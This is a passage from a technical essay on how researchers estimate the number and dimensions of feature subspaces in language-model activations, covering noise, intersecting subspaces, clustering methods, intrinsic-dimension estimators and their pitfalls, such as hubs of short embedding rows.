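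*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) used the noise edge in this way to shrink networks. The method estimates the noise variance starting from a chosen quantile of the eigenvalues, keeps the directions above the edge, and retrains the smaller network to imitate the larger one. It removed 81 percent of the parameters of BERT-base, an older language model, and average accuracy on three tasks rose by 1.8 percent. This is a good result for compression but weaker evidence about dimension, because the retraining can make up for lost directions, and because Ettori found the best quantile, near the median, by comparing accuracy and size at different settings.

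The number of weak directions also depends on layer width. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, trained small models with feed-forward layers of eight widths. Doubling the width roughly doubled the effective rank, which is sensitive to weak directions, but raised the participation ratio, a count that gives most weight to strong directions, by only 33 to 52 percent. Most of the added directions were weak ones, which are the most sensitive to the choice of cut-off.

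### Other features as noise

In a sum of subspaces, the noise around one feature includes all the other features that are active with it. In the earlier example of 100 feature planes with two active at a time, suppose an active feature has variance 1 in each of its two directions. If the other 99 features are equally likely to accompany feature A, then across the activations where A is active, each adds a variance of about 0.01 in each direction of its own plane. The spectrum of these activations has two eigenvalues near 1 and 198 near 0.01, and the gap between the two groups correctly gives A a dimension of two.

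This depends on the other features being equally common and equally strong. If feature B accompanies A half the time, it adds two eigenvalues of 0.5, and A appears to have four dimensions. A feature that accompanies A a tenth of the time but has ten times the variance adds two eigenvalues as large as A's. Real features seem to be very unequal. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the average squared activation of SAE features follows an approximate power law over its middle range, with exponents of 1.03 to 1.27. At an exponent of 1.1, the 1,000th feature has about a thirteenth of the energy of the 100th.

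More data won't remove this kind of noise. As $N$ grows, the noise edge falls towards $\sigma^2$, but the eigenvalues that B adds stay where they are, so they become easier to detect. Parallel analysis would be right to count them too, because they reflect real correlations between coordinates, but its result would estimate the dimension of everything that varies among the chosen activations, not the dimension of A.

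Dalili and Mahdavi account for this interference when they extend their lower bound on the number of SAE directions from one feature to a sum of features. They add $\mu s t$ to the noise, where $s$ is the number of active features, $t$ is the maximum length of a feature's contribution, and $\mu$ limits the overlap between subspaces. With $\mu = 0.1$ and five active features, the extra term is $0.5t$, half the maximum length of one feature's contribution. This is a worst case, and interference from many unrelated features would partly cancel.

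Researchers can cancel much more of the noise when they can already name the feature. To plot the circle of months in Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi put the twelve month names into the same sentences and subtracted each sentence's average activation across the months, which removed whatever its twelve versions had in common. The differences between twelve activations span at most 11 dimensions, so this can't show that a feature has more than 11. It also can't find features that nobody has thought to vary.

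## What goes wrong when subspaces intersect

When two subspaces intersect, a direction can be easy to detect but belong to both. This is a different problem from noise, which can hide a weak direction. Small angles between subspaces have an effect similar to intersection, because many points may lie close to both subspaces even if they have no direction in common. More data doesn't remove the overlap in either case.

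### Why subspaces share directions

Two random subspaces of dimensions $d_1$ and $d_2$ in a $D$-dimensional space share $d_1 + d_2 - D$ dimensions, or none if this number is negative. For example, two random planes share a line in three dimensions but meet only at the origin in 4,096 dimensions.

Random subspaces are also nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. According to *A geometric analysis of subspace clustering with outliers* (Soltanolkotabi and Candès, 2011), the cosine of the smallest principal angle between two random $d$-dimensional subspaces of a $D$-dimensional space is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/D}$. For two random planes in 4,096 dimensions, this angle is typically about 88 degrees, and even for the closest pair among a hundred such planes, it is usually about 86 degrees.

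Features that share a direction in a language model are therefore probably related. For example, the weekday cone has an intensity direction, and the months might share it.

The analysis can also create intersections. Projecting a hundred planes to three dimensions, as the polynomial approach may do, makes every pair share a line. Intersections also appear when the analysis looks for a union of subspaces but each activation is a sum of vectors from several subspaces. In the earlier example of 100 feature planes with two active at a time, each of the 4,950 four-dimensional subspaces shares a whole plane with 196 others, even if the feature planes are perpendicular.

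### Two planes that share a line

Take two planes in three dimensions that share a line and are tilted by an angle $\varphi$. Each point has two standard normal coordinates, $a$ along the shared line and $b$ across it, so its distance from the other plane is $|b|\sin\varphi$. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a point within 0.2 of the other plane (two noise units) is hard to assign. Before noise is added, the share of such points is

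$$P\left(|b| < \frac{0.2}{\sin\varphi}\right).$$

Soltanolkotabi and Candés measure the overlap between two $d$-dimensional subspaces by their affinity, which combines all the principal angles:

$$\text{aff} = \sqrt{\cos^2\theta_1 + \dots + \cos^2\theta_d}.$$

Dividing this by $\sqrt d$ gives 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. The result is also the typical size of the inner product between random unit vectors from different subspaces, divided by the typical size for two from the same subspace.

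| Angle between the planes | Points within two noise units of the other plane | Affinity divided by √d |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 16% | 0.71 |
| 30° | 31% | 0.94 |
| 10° | 75% | 0.99 |

When the planes are 10 degrees apart, inner products between vectors in different planes are almost as large as those between vectors in the same plane. The merging method of Menon and colleagues compares the two distributions of angles, which then differ too little to give much information about whether to merge the planes.

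The proportion of points that lie close to both subspaces also falls as the number of unshared directions grows. If two perpendicular planes meet only at the origin, 2 percent of the points on each plane are within 0.2 of the other, because both coordinates of a point have to be small. If each subspace has four unshared directions, all perpendicular to the other subspace, the figure is 0.02 percent, however many directions they share. Intersections are therefore most harmful to low-dimensional subspaces, such as the plane of a circular feature.

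### False edges in the graph

Spectral methods count the connected components of a graph whose edges should link only points from the same subspace. Near an intersection, points from the other subspace can reproduce a point just as well as points from its own, so false edges appear and can merge two components into one. Liang and colleagues explain that intersections can also lead to several redundant clusters, because points near an intersection may be closer to points from the other subspace than to points from their own.

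Low-rank representation is especially sensitive to shared directions, because its guarantee requires independent subspaces. The table gives the eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian for two planes with many noise-free points on each:

| Planes | Eigenvalues below 1 | Soft-threshold count, τ = 0.2 or less | Eigengap count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet only at the origin | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 2 or 6 (tied) |
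| Share a line | 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.65, 0.65 | 1 | 5 |

When the planes share a line, neither rule gives two. Without noise, the angle between the planes makes no difference, because the method's matrix $VV^\top$ stays the same under any invertible linear map of the data, and such a map can change the angle.

Sparse subspace clustering copes better, although its early guarantees also excluded intersections. Elhamifar and Vidal proved that no false edges appear if the cosine of the smallest principal angle is below a certain bound, which is always less than $1/\sqrt d$. A shared direction makes the cosine 1, so the condition can't hold. Soltanolkotabi and Candés replaced it with a condition on the affinity. For equal-sized subspaces with $\rho d + 1$ random points on each and $N$ points in total, it is

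$$\frac{\text{aff}}{\sqrt d} < \frac{c\sqrt{\log\rho}}{8\sqrt2\,\log N},$$

leaving out a term that adjusts the probability of failure. They take $c = 1/\sqrt8$ when the points are dense enough.

This condition allows intersections in principle, since only the combined overlap has to be small, but its constants make it very strict in practice. For two planes with 1,000 points each, the right-hand side is below 0.02, while planes that share a line have a combined overlap of at least 0.71. Even with the most favourable number of points, two subspaces that share one direction can meet the condition only if each has at least about 47,000 dimensions, and the whole activation space in the earlier examples has only 4,096.

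The method works much better than its proof guarantees. Soltanolkotabi and Candés tested it on two 10-dimensional subspaces in 200 dimensions, with 200 points on each. It produced no false edges when the subspaces shared up to three directions. With up to six, it still grouped the points almost perfectly, although the researchers supplied the number of subspaces.

They also tried ten random 30-dimensional subspaces in 50 dimensions, where every pair shares ten directions. The graph from sparse subspace clustering still had a detectable eigengap, with or without noise, but the graph from low-rank representation had none. So an intersection can rule out a guarantee for sparse subspace clustering without making it fail. But these subspaces also had many unshared directions, so the results may not carry over to planes.

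### One subspace can fall apart

For the count to be correct, the graph must have no false edges, and the points within each subspace must form a single component. Nasihatkon and Hartley (2011), in *Graph Connectivity In Sparse Subspace Clustering*, studied the second requirement for a single subspace without noise. They proved that the sparse graph is connected in two and three dimensions if the points are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignments. In four or more dimensions, they found a counterexample that still holds after small random changes to the points.

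In the two-dimensional proof, each point and its opposite lie on a circle. Every point links to one neighbour on each side, so following the links in one direction leads all the way round. A second component would have to overlap with this loop, but Nasihatkon and Hartley show that overlapping neighbourhoods always produce a link, so the two would be connected. In four dimensions, two sets of neighbourhoods can exist without overlapping each other.

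Wang, Wang and Singh (2015), in *Graph Connectivity in Noisy Sparse Subspace Clustering*, tested such a case. Their points in each four-dimensional subspace had the form

$$(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \pm0.2, \pm0.2) \quad \text{or} \quad (\pm0.2, \pm0.2, \cos\theta, \sin\theta),$$

which makes two rings, one near the plane of the first two coordinates and the other near the plane of the last two. They placed two of these subspaces in five dimensions, so the subspaces shared three directions. There were few false edges, but the points formed four clusters, one for each ring. Dividing the graph into two groups put only 73 percent of the points in the right group without noise, and 77 percent with noise.

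Without noise, this over-segmentation is easy to repair by merging components that have the same span. If the points are in general position and there are no false edges, every component contains enough points to span its subspace, so merging gives the right number of subspaces. In the test, merging raised the accuracy to 99 percent.

With noise, no two spans are exactly equal, so Wang and colleagues instead merge the components whose spans have the smallest principal angles between them. This raised the accuracy to 93 percent. But this version can't estimate the number of subspaces or their common dimension, because the user has to supply both. Its guarantee also requires the noise to be below a limit that is at most 1/32 of a point's length and usually far smaller.

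Even low-dimensional subspaces can be split. *Unbiased Sparse Subspace Clustering By Selective Pursuit* (2016) shows that unevenly spread points in a two-dimensional subspace can form two almost separate clusters. The graph is still connected, but the links between the clusters are so weak that counting eigenvalues may give two subspaces instead of one.

Elhamifar and Vidal proposed a penalty that encourages points in the same subspace to use some of the same neighbours, which strengthens the connections within that subspace. If the penalty is too strong, it also connects different subspaces. In their example of three lines in a plane, the graph can end up with one component instead of three.

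### Neighbourhoods that contain two subspaces

Local methods make errors when a neighbourhood includes points from both subspaces. Suppose a point on one plane is at distance 1 from another plane, and both planes have the same uniform density. A ball of radius 1 around the point contains an area of $\pi$ from the point's own plane and none from the other. A ball of radius 2 contains $4\pi$ from the point's own plane and $3\pi$ from the other. The number of neighbours grows by a factor of seven, so the estimated dimension is $\log 7/\log 2 \approx 2.8$.

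At a point on the line where the two planes intersect, doubling the neighbourhood's radius quadruples the area of each plane inside it, so distance-based methods correctly estimate two dimensions. Local PCA finds three, because the two planes together span three dimensions. Near the line, distance-based estimates can be wrong, and local PCA also finds three if the neighbourhood is large enough to include part of both planes.

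Zhang, Szlam and colleagues (2010), in *Hybrid Linear Modeling via Local Best-fit Flats*, adjust the size of each neighbourhood to reduce this mixing. For a given dimension $d$, they fit a $d$-dimensional flat (a subspace that need not pass through the origin) to a point's nearest neighbours and calculate

$$\beta_2 = \frac{\text{root-mean-square distance from the flat}}{\text{radius of the neighbourhood}}.$$

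In a very small neighbourhood, noise makes this ratio large. The ratio falls as the neighbourhood grows, then rises when points from another subspace enter. The method stops at the first minimum, so it chooses smaller neighbourhoods near intersections.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this minimum occurs at a radius between $r_0$ and $1.09r_0$, where $r_0$ is the distance to the nearest other subspace, including the band of noise around it. The proof requires the noise band's half-width to be less than 2 percent of $r_0$. In the two-plane example with a half-width of 0.1, $r_0$ would have to exceed 5, which almost never happens with standard normal coordinates. The guarantee therefore almost never applies to that example, but the method can still work.

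To count subspaces, the researchers fit different numbers of flats and look for the number beyond which the error stops falling quickly. They tested this on simulated data with noise of 0.05, 100 trials per arrangement, and the correct dimension supplied. The table shows how often the count was wrong:

| Subspaces | Shared by each pair | Wrong, any angles | Wrong, angles of at least 22.5° |
|---|---|---|---|
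| Six lines in 3 dimensions | Only the origin | 58% | 2% |
| Four planes in 3 dimensions | A line | 32% | 6% |
| Three 3-dimensional subspaces in 4 dimensions | A plane | 12% | 5% |
| Two 10-dimensional subspaces in 15 dimensions | Five dimensions | 0% | 0% |

Small angles caused more errors than shared directions. The six lines shared no direction but produced the most errors, and nearly all of these disappeared when the angles between the lines were larger. Restricting the angles between the planes reduced the error from 32 to 6 percent, even though the planes still shared lines. In five dimensions, where four random planes meet only at the origin, the error was 2 percent.

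The method failed on photographs from Extended Yale B because the subspaces for different people were too close. With two people, more than two-thirds of the photographs were closer to the other person's subspace than to their own fourth-nearest neighbour, so almost no neighbourhood contained photographs of only one person. Removing the two strongest principal components reduced the share of misplaced photographs from 32 to 8 percent. Even then, the estimated number of people was wrong in 62 percent of trials with two people and 84 percent with six.

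Removing shared directions could help with activations too, but it changes the subspaces' dimensions. If we remove the shared line from the two-plane example, two lines remain, so the number of subspaces is still correct but each has lost a dimension.

### Polynomials and description length

Polynomial equations handle exact intersections well. The planes $y = 0$ and $z = 0$ share the $x$-axis, and the equation $yz = 0$ describes both. The gradient of $yz$ is $(0, z, y)$, which is normal to the plane at every point on either plane except along the shared line, where it is zero.

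Noise makes the gradients near this line unreliable. If noise moves a point on the plane $z = 0$ from $(1, b, 0)$ to $(1, b, 0.1)$, the gradient tilts by 6 degrees when $b = 1$ and by 27 degrees when $b = 0.2$. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPCA's rank test gave the wrong number in every trial with planes or larger subspaces. Some of those trials used planes that met only at the origin in the original five-dimensional space, so shared directions in the data can't be the only cause.

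Description length can favour merging subspaces even when there are plenty of data. The table applies the coding formula of Ma and colleagues to the two-plane example, with 1,000 points on each plane and an allowed error equal to the noise:

| Angle | Bits as one group | Bits as two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 18,100 | 16,388 |
| 30° | 16,392 | 16,388 |
| 10° | 14,821 | 16,388 |

At 30 degrees, the one-group and two-group descriptions are almost equally long, and at 10 degrees the one-group description is clearly shorter. More points would not change this, because recording which plane a point belongs to takes one bit, while separating the planes saves only about 0.23 bits per point. Reducing the allowed error would raise the saving to at most 0.4 bits. The code uses a full bit for every label, even when a point is so close to both planes that its label hardly matters.

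### What learned dictionaries assume

In their model of activations, Dalili and Mahdavi assume that feature subspaces are nearly perpendicular. They did not establish this by measuring language models. Their condition for identifying the active features is $s < \frac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$, where $s$ is the number of features active at once and $\mu$ is the largest overlap between any two subspaces. If two subspaces share a direction, $\mu = 1$ and the condition becomes $s < 1$, which allows no active features. Even two active features require $\mu$ to be below 1/3, so every pair of subspaces must be more than 70.5 degrees apart.

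Because $\mu$ describes the worst pair, a single intersection among thousands of features removes the guarantee for all of them. A dictionary could still work, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the groups in their dictionary are allowed to overlap.

However, some of the ambiguity is unavoidable. Suppose feature A occupies the $xy$-plane, feature B occupies the $xz$-plane, and their sum is $(3,1,2)$. A could have contributed $(a,1,0)$ and B $(3-a,0,2)$ for any $a$, so the sum alone doesn't determine how much each contributed along the shared $x$-axis. Both features must be active, because only A can contribute to $y$ and only B can contribute to $z$. If the sum is $(3,0,0)$, we can't tell which features are active, since either could have produced it alone.

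A dictionary that can use three groups at a time could also represent these activations with three separate lines, which would give a count of three instead of two. Penalizing overlap could instead make the count too low. If two real features share directions, Jerpelea and Ananthram's Tournament Top-K rule may skip one of them as a duplicate.

Huang and Hahn's neighbor distance minimization can't represent subspaces that share a direction, because it divides the space into perpendicular parts. In this example, it could assign the $x$-axis to A and leave B with only the $z$-axis, or it could combine everything into one three-dimensional part. It could not return two planes, because any two planes through the origin in three dimensions share at least a line.

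## What neighbour-based estimates measure in language models

Neighbour-based estimates of dimension can differ widely for the same language model. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) reports a median dimension of 389 at short distances and 14 at longer ones for GPT-2's token embeddings. These are the fixed vectors that the model looks up for each token before it uses any context. Later layers turn them into activations that depend on the preceding text. Estimates for those activations also vary, depending on the layer, the sample of text and the neighbourhood scale.

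### A test for smooth surfaces

Most estimators assume that the data lie on a **manifold**, a space that looks flat up close and has the same dimension everywhere, such as the surface of a sphere. Robinson and colleagues tested this by counting how many other tokens lie within a given distance of each token. If the tokens lie on a manifold, plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the distance gives a straight line whose slope is the dimension. A significant change in slope at short distances is evidence against a manifold.

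They also tested a looser model, called a fibre bundle, in which the slope may fall as the distance grows. Points in a long, narrow strip behave this way, because the strip looks two-dimensional at distances below its width and one-dimensional beyond that. A rising slope is evidence against both models, and neighbouring subspaces can produce one. In the earlier example of a point at distance 1 from a second plane, the slope rises from 2 to about 2.8 once the neighbourhood reaches that plane.

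The table shows how many tokens failed each test at a significance level of 0.001, with the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the estimated dimensions:

| Model | Tokens | Not a manifold | Not a fibre bundle | Dimensions, short distances | Dimensions, longer distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 20, 389, 531 | 8, 14, 32 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096, 4,096, 4,096 | 8, 11, 14 |
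| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 9, 48, 220 | 5, 6, 9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 2, 108, 235 | 2, 5, 145 |

About one token in a thousand failed the manifold test, the same rate at which uncorrected tests at this significance level would reject by chance. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing. The smallest p-value in each model also stays below 0.01 when multiplied by the number of tokens, so a few of the irregularities are probably real, though the totals are less convincing.

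A failed test can also mean that the surface is smooth but bends more sharply than the test allows. The researchers set this limit by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. Passing the test is not evidence for a manifold.

They suggest that some irregularities come from words with several meanings, such as "affect" and "monitor". But Llemma and Mistral have quite different irregular tokens despite having identical vocabularies, so word meanings can't be the whole explanation. They also use a theorem about typical transformers to predict less stable responses to prompts containing irregular tokens, but they did not measure any responses.

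Their other argument is that the local dimension varies too much for the embeddings to form a single manifold. However, some of the short-distance dimensions are hard to take literally. With a slope of 4,096, the count would grow from one token to all 32,016 while the distance grew by only 0.25 percent. A slope this steep shows that many tokens are at almost the same distance, which can happen without them filling 4,096 dimensions.

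### Short rows near the origin

Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, found one way that neighbour-based estimates of dimension can be too high. A model stores its embeddings in a table with one row per token, and in many models a small share of the rows are much shorter than the rest, so they lie near the origin. Unrelated rows are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so two of length 1 are about 1.41 apart, but a row near the origin is only about 1 away from each. The nearest neighbours of an ordinary row may therefore be unrelated short rows.

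Suppose an ordinary row of length 1 has two short rows as its nearest neighbours, with lengths 0.1 and 0.12, both perpendicular to it. Their distances from it are 1.0050 and 1.0072, so the TwoNN ratio is 1.0022 and the estimate at that row is about 460, although three rows can't span more than three dimensions.

Quemy calls the cluster of short rows a hub. In Qwen 3.8-27B, the shortest tenth of the rows contained the nearest neighbour of 99.7 percent of the other rows.

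The hub changes a published result about Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data. Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki (2025), in *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings*, applied the Levina–Bickel estimator with five neighbours. The estimated dimension rose from 25 for the model with 410 million parameters to 122 for the one with 12 billion. Quemy reproduced these values, then repeated the estimate without the shortest tenth of the rows, and again with every row scaled to length 1:

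| Model | All rows | Without the shortest tenth | All rows scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 27 | 10 | 11 |
| Pythia 410M | 25 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 34 | 10 | 10 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 78 | 15 | 15 |
| Pythia 12B | 122 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-2 | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Gemma 4 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 754 | 74 | 34 |
| GLM-4.7 | 71 | 18 | 90 |

The correction removes most of the growth with model size. The corrected values still rise from about 10 to 17, although Quemy describes them as flat. Two controls support the explanation. Removing a random tenth of the rows slightly raised most estimates, and removing the shortest tenth hardly changed the estimate for Gemma 4, whose rows all have the same length.

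A few short rows can change the estimate. Pythia 160M's table has 27 padding rows, which correspond to no token. When Quemy removed the shortest tenth of the rows but left these 27 in place, the estimate was 26 instead of 10.

Kataiwa and colleagues had some independent support for their value of 25. When they retrained the embedding table of Pythia 410M with updates of limited rank, the results were clearly worse below a rank of about 25. But this rank is the linear dimension of a change to the table, and it can be larger than the table's intrinsic dimension.

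The hub also explains most of the high dimension estimates in GPT-2. Quemy ran Robinson and colleagues' test on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens. Removing the shortest tenth of the rows lowered the median dimension at short distances from 507 to 41, and the share of tokens above 300 from 82 percent to zero. At longer distances, where the hub matters less, the median rose from 46 to 57.

The estimate for GPT-2's whole table barely changed because it is a harmonic mean, which gives high values little weight. If half the tokens have dimension 10 and half have 500, the harmonic mean is about 20. Lowering the 500s to 40 reduces the harmonic mean only to 16, while the ordinary mean falls from 255 to 25.

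Formal tests rejected the manifold hypothesis for three of the 4,000 tokens before the removal and two after. These numbers are too small to show whether the hub affects the test, and uncorrected tests would reject about four tokens by chance. Quemy's result therefore undermines the argument from varying dimensions but has little bearing on the slope test. Counting subspaces by their different local dimensions could also mislead, because one cluster of short rows caused most of the variation here.

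The corrected estimates may not be local either. If an ordinary row is closer to the origin than to any other ordinary row of the same length, the angle between it and the nearest such row is more than 60 degrees. Without the hub, the neighbourhoods of these rows are about as wide as the whole cloud, so an estimate of 10 to 17 dimensions may not describe any small, nearly flat patch.

### Why estimates rise from layer to layer

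Quemy's results concern only embedding tables. For activations, studies usually find that the estimated dimension rises in the early layers and falls later, and some researchers interpret the peak as a sign that the model is forming abstractions. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension cannot rise this way if every layer is **Lipschitz**, meaning that the layer never increases the distance between two points by more than some constant factor. Most standard layers satisfy this condition, and attention layers do if their inputs are bounded.

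The proof defines the dimension at a point $x$ by how quickly the probability $\mu$ of landing in a ball around it falls as the radius shrinks:

$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0}\frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

A Lipschitz layer $f$ maps the ball of radius $r$ around $x$ into the ball of radius $Lr$ around $f(x)$, so the second ball has at least as much probability as the first. The factor $L$ adds the constant $\log L$ to the denominator, which does not affect the limit because $\log r$ goes to minus infinity. The dimension at $f(x)$ is therefore at most the dimension at $x$.

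Schulte and Rügamer took the last activation from each of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, and applied Gride at six neighbourhood scales, up to the 64th neighbour. The estimated dimension increased in the early layers of all three models.

They also prove a stronger result for language models. A finite vocabulary allows only countably many texts of finite length, so each layer can produce only countably many activations. A countable set has dimension zero, so every positive estimate is wrong by this definition.

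One reply is that the definition describes dimension at an infinitely small scale, while the estimators measure it at the distance between neighbouring data points. If 1,000 points are spread over a strip of length 1 and width 0.0001, neighbours are typically farther apart than the strip is wide, so TwoNN returns a dimension of about one. A linear layer that stretches the width by a factor of 10,000 turns the strip into a square, and the estimate rises to about two. The layer is Lipschitz and the true dimension is two throughout, but the rise reflects a real change in the arrangement of the points. Similarly, a fine grid of separate points has dimension zero at an infinitely small scale but looks like a plane at larger scales.

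This is a good reply, but it means that the standard proofs that these estimators converge to the dimension no longer apply. As Schulte and Rügamer explain, those proofs let the neighbourhoods shrink to zero. An estimate at a fixed scale describes how neighbours are arranged at that scale, so researchers need to report the scale with it.

Another reply is that attention brings information from earlier positions into the last one. Suppose an earlier position holds a number $a$ and the last position holds an independent number $b$. If attention copies $a$ into an unused coordinate of the last position, the activation there varies in two dimensions instead of one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the whole sequence already had two dimensions. But studies of language models usually analyse only the last position, where the true dimension can rise. In convolutional image networks,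 the estimates also rise, but researchers compare whole layers, so only the argument about scale applies.

Schulte and Rügamer also examined what drives the estimates. In early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which brings their ratios closer to 1. If the first two neighbours are at distances 10 and 12 and both distances grow by 10, the TwoNN estimate rises from 5.5 to 10.5. The number of coordinates can't be the cause, since it is 4,096 in every layer, and the average angle between activations changed little. The activations got longer, but scaling all of them equally would not change any ratio.

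The estimates closely followed the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, which is the logarithm of the effective rank that Fel and colleagues computed for their blocks. This suggests that neighbour-based estimates largely track a linear property of the activations. However, the evidence is only that the curves look similar across layers, and the two quantities can differ. For points sampled densely from a circle, for example, the effective rank is two but TwoNN returns one.

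### When the neighbours come from other words

The choice of text also affects the estimates. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, varied how many different words the sampled texts end with. They collected passages of three complete sentences and part of a fourth, cut off at a noun, and recorded the activation at that noun. They used eleven datasets of 10,000 passages each, and the number of different final nouns in a dataset ranged from one to 10,000.

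They used Gride with the ratio of the distances to neighbours $k/2$ and $k$. Activations of the same word tend to cluster together, so the result depends on whether these neighbours belong to the same word. If the dataset has $N$ passages and $n$ different nouns, each noun has $m = N/n$ samples. Once $k$ reaches $m$, the farther neighbour has to be another noun. For $k = 128$:

| Different nouns | Samples of each | 64th neighbour | 128th neighbour |
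|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | Can be the same noun | Can be the same noun |
| 100 | 100 | Can be the same noun | Must be another noun |
| 250 | 40 | Must be another noun | Must be another noun |

The estimate measures how one word's activation varies with its context when there are 25 nouns, and how different words are arranged when there are 250. Osman and colleagues call these the local and global regimes. Local estimates were higher with fewer nouns, perhaps because more samples of each noun reveal more of its variation. Global estimates rose with the number of nouns, then levelled off.

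The formula $n = N/k$ for the start of the change follows from simple counting. In experiments, the estimates shifted where it predicts at all six scales from 16 to 512 neighbours and in eight models. The Levina–Bickel estimator gave the same pattern. The clustering assumption holds well in early and middle layers, where almost all of the nearest $m-1$ neighbours came from the same noun. In the final layers, this share fell to between 20 and 40 percent for datasets with many nouns, which is still far above chance.

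Comparing the dimensions of nouns and prepositions can mislead when the two are in different regimes. In ordinary text, nouns had a much higher estimated dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. But the 10,000 noun samples covered more than 2,600 words, with fewer than four samples per word on average, while the preposition samples covered about 43 words, with more than 200 samples per word on average. So at $k = 128$, the nouns were mostly in the global regime and the prepositions mostly in the local one. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words from each class and 400 samples of each word, the prepositions had the higher estimated dimension.

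In the matched comparison, the activation of a given preposition varies in more directions across contexts than that of a given noun, at that scale. This doesn't establish that prepositions occupy a larger subspace.

The single-noun dataset also supports the reply about attention. Every passage ends in the same word, so the last position always starts from the same embedding, and all the variation in later layers must come from the context.

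These criticisms affect some patterns in the estimates less than the values themselves. Osman and colleagues found the peak in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B in both regimes, so differences in vocabulary are unlikely to have caused it. A sharper second peak in the late layers appeared only in datasets near the change of regime, and they consider it an artefact. The middle-layer peak is therefore reasonable evidence that the arrangement of activations changes there. It isn't evidence that a feature gains a particular number of dimensions, because an activation's neighbourhood reflects every feature that varies within it.

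### Checks for a dimension estimate

Scaling the vectors to equal length is an easy test for a hub. If the estimate changes a lot, many of the neighbours were probably short vectors. Scaling can also create a hub, as it did in GLM-4.7. That model has 485 rows of almost zero length that all point in the same direction. Scaling put them in the same place, and the estimate rose to 90. Removing the shortest tenth of the rows before scaling gave an estimate of 17, so both corrections are worth trying.

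Scaling can also remove a real dimension. If points fill a plane, scaling them to length 1 puts them on a circle, and the estimate falls from two to one. The weekday cone would similarly lose its intensity direction. A lower estimate after scaling therefore doesn't always mean the original was inflated.

**Varying the scale and the sample size** shows how much a result depends on each. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) takes neighbours from a fixed set of 15,000 texts, separate from the texts whose dimension it estimates. Increasing this set from 12,000 to 15,000 texts changed the median estimate by at most 2.5 percent for neighbourhoods of 50 to 1,000 texts.

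Domenichelli and colleagues point out that a stable estimate is not necessarily local. Their main analysis uses 1,000 neighbours, a fifteenth of the whole set. Estimates for embedding tables can be far less stable. For Pythia 160M, Quemy's TwoNN estimate fell from 161 with 1,000 random rows to 14 with the full table.

**Matching the vocabulary** means giving each group the same number of different words and the same number of samples per word, then comparing the neighbourhood scale with the number of samples per word. Osman and colleagues warn that other differences, such as specialized subject matter, could also change how tightly activations cluster. These differences are harder to match because they have no simple count.

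**Testing on planted dimensions** means running the estimator on artificial data whose dimension is known. Quemy planted dimensions of 5, 15, 40 and 80 and got estimates of 5, 14, 28 and 45. Kataiwa and colleagues got an estimate of 130 for 100,000 random points that filled 300 dimensions, so an estimate near 130 from their method could come from data with a much larger true dimension.

Estimators also differ on these tests. On planted data of dimension 100, Domenichelli and colleagues found that the Levina–Bickel estimate was far too low, while two estimators that use other properties of the neighbourhood performed poorly mainly when the neighbourhood was very small. On real activations, the Levina–Bickel estimates were also lower and changed less from layer to layer, so a weak peak can be partly due to the estimator.

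Success on planted data is less informative than failure. *Why We Need New Benchmarks for Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (Tempczyk et al., 2026) reports that accuracy on simple manifolds does not carry over to other kinds of data. In Quemy's tests, for example, adding an artificial hub of up to 20 percent of the points left the median estimate at the planted value, although real hubs inflate the estimates for many embedding tables. Planted data should therefore resemble the real data as closely as possible, including in the number of points, their lengths and the number of samples per word.

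## Whether activations contain one right number of subspaces

Researchers can check an estimator on planted data because they chose the number of subspaces and their dimensions. They have no such known values for a trained network, and there may be no single correct answer. The most basic disagreement is over whether to count the subspaces that activations lie in or the features that add up to produce those activations.

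### Union and sum can describe the same points

Suppose a model has 1,000 independent feature planes and each activation combines three of them. The sum model has 1,000 subspaces to find. A union model needs a six-dimensional subspace for every combination of three planes, which makes

$$\binom{1000}{3} = 166{,}167{,}000.$$

With four of the 1,000 planes active at a time, a union of subspaces needs about 41 billion subspaces, one for each combination. With three active, each subspace has six dimensions and takes at least six points to fit, so the union would still need about a billion activations spread evenly over the combinations. By contrast, each of the 1,000 individual features appears about 3,000 times in a million activations.

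As in the smaller example of 100 planes, a local estimator returns the combined dimension of the active features, which is six here if the points fill the planes. Two active three-dimensional features or six active lines would give the same estimate.

When every combination occurs, the union and the sum contain exactly the same points, so measuring where the points lie cannot distinguish them. The sum is a much shorter description because the same planes recur in different combinations. If the model instead used 200 fixed triples with no plane in common, this advantage would disappear, and a researcher could report either 600 planes or 200 six-dimensional features. The definition of Engels and colleagues would separate the planes only if their coordinates varied independently. Real text is presumably somewhere in between, since weekdays probably appear with months more often than with chemical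 terms.

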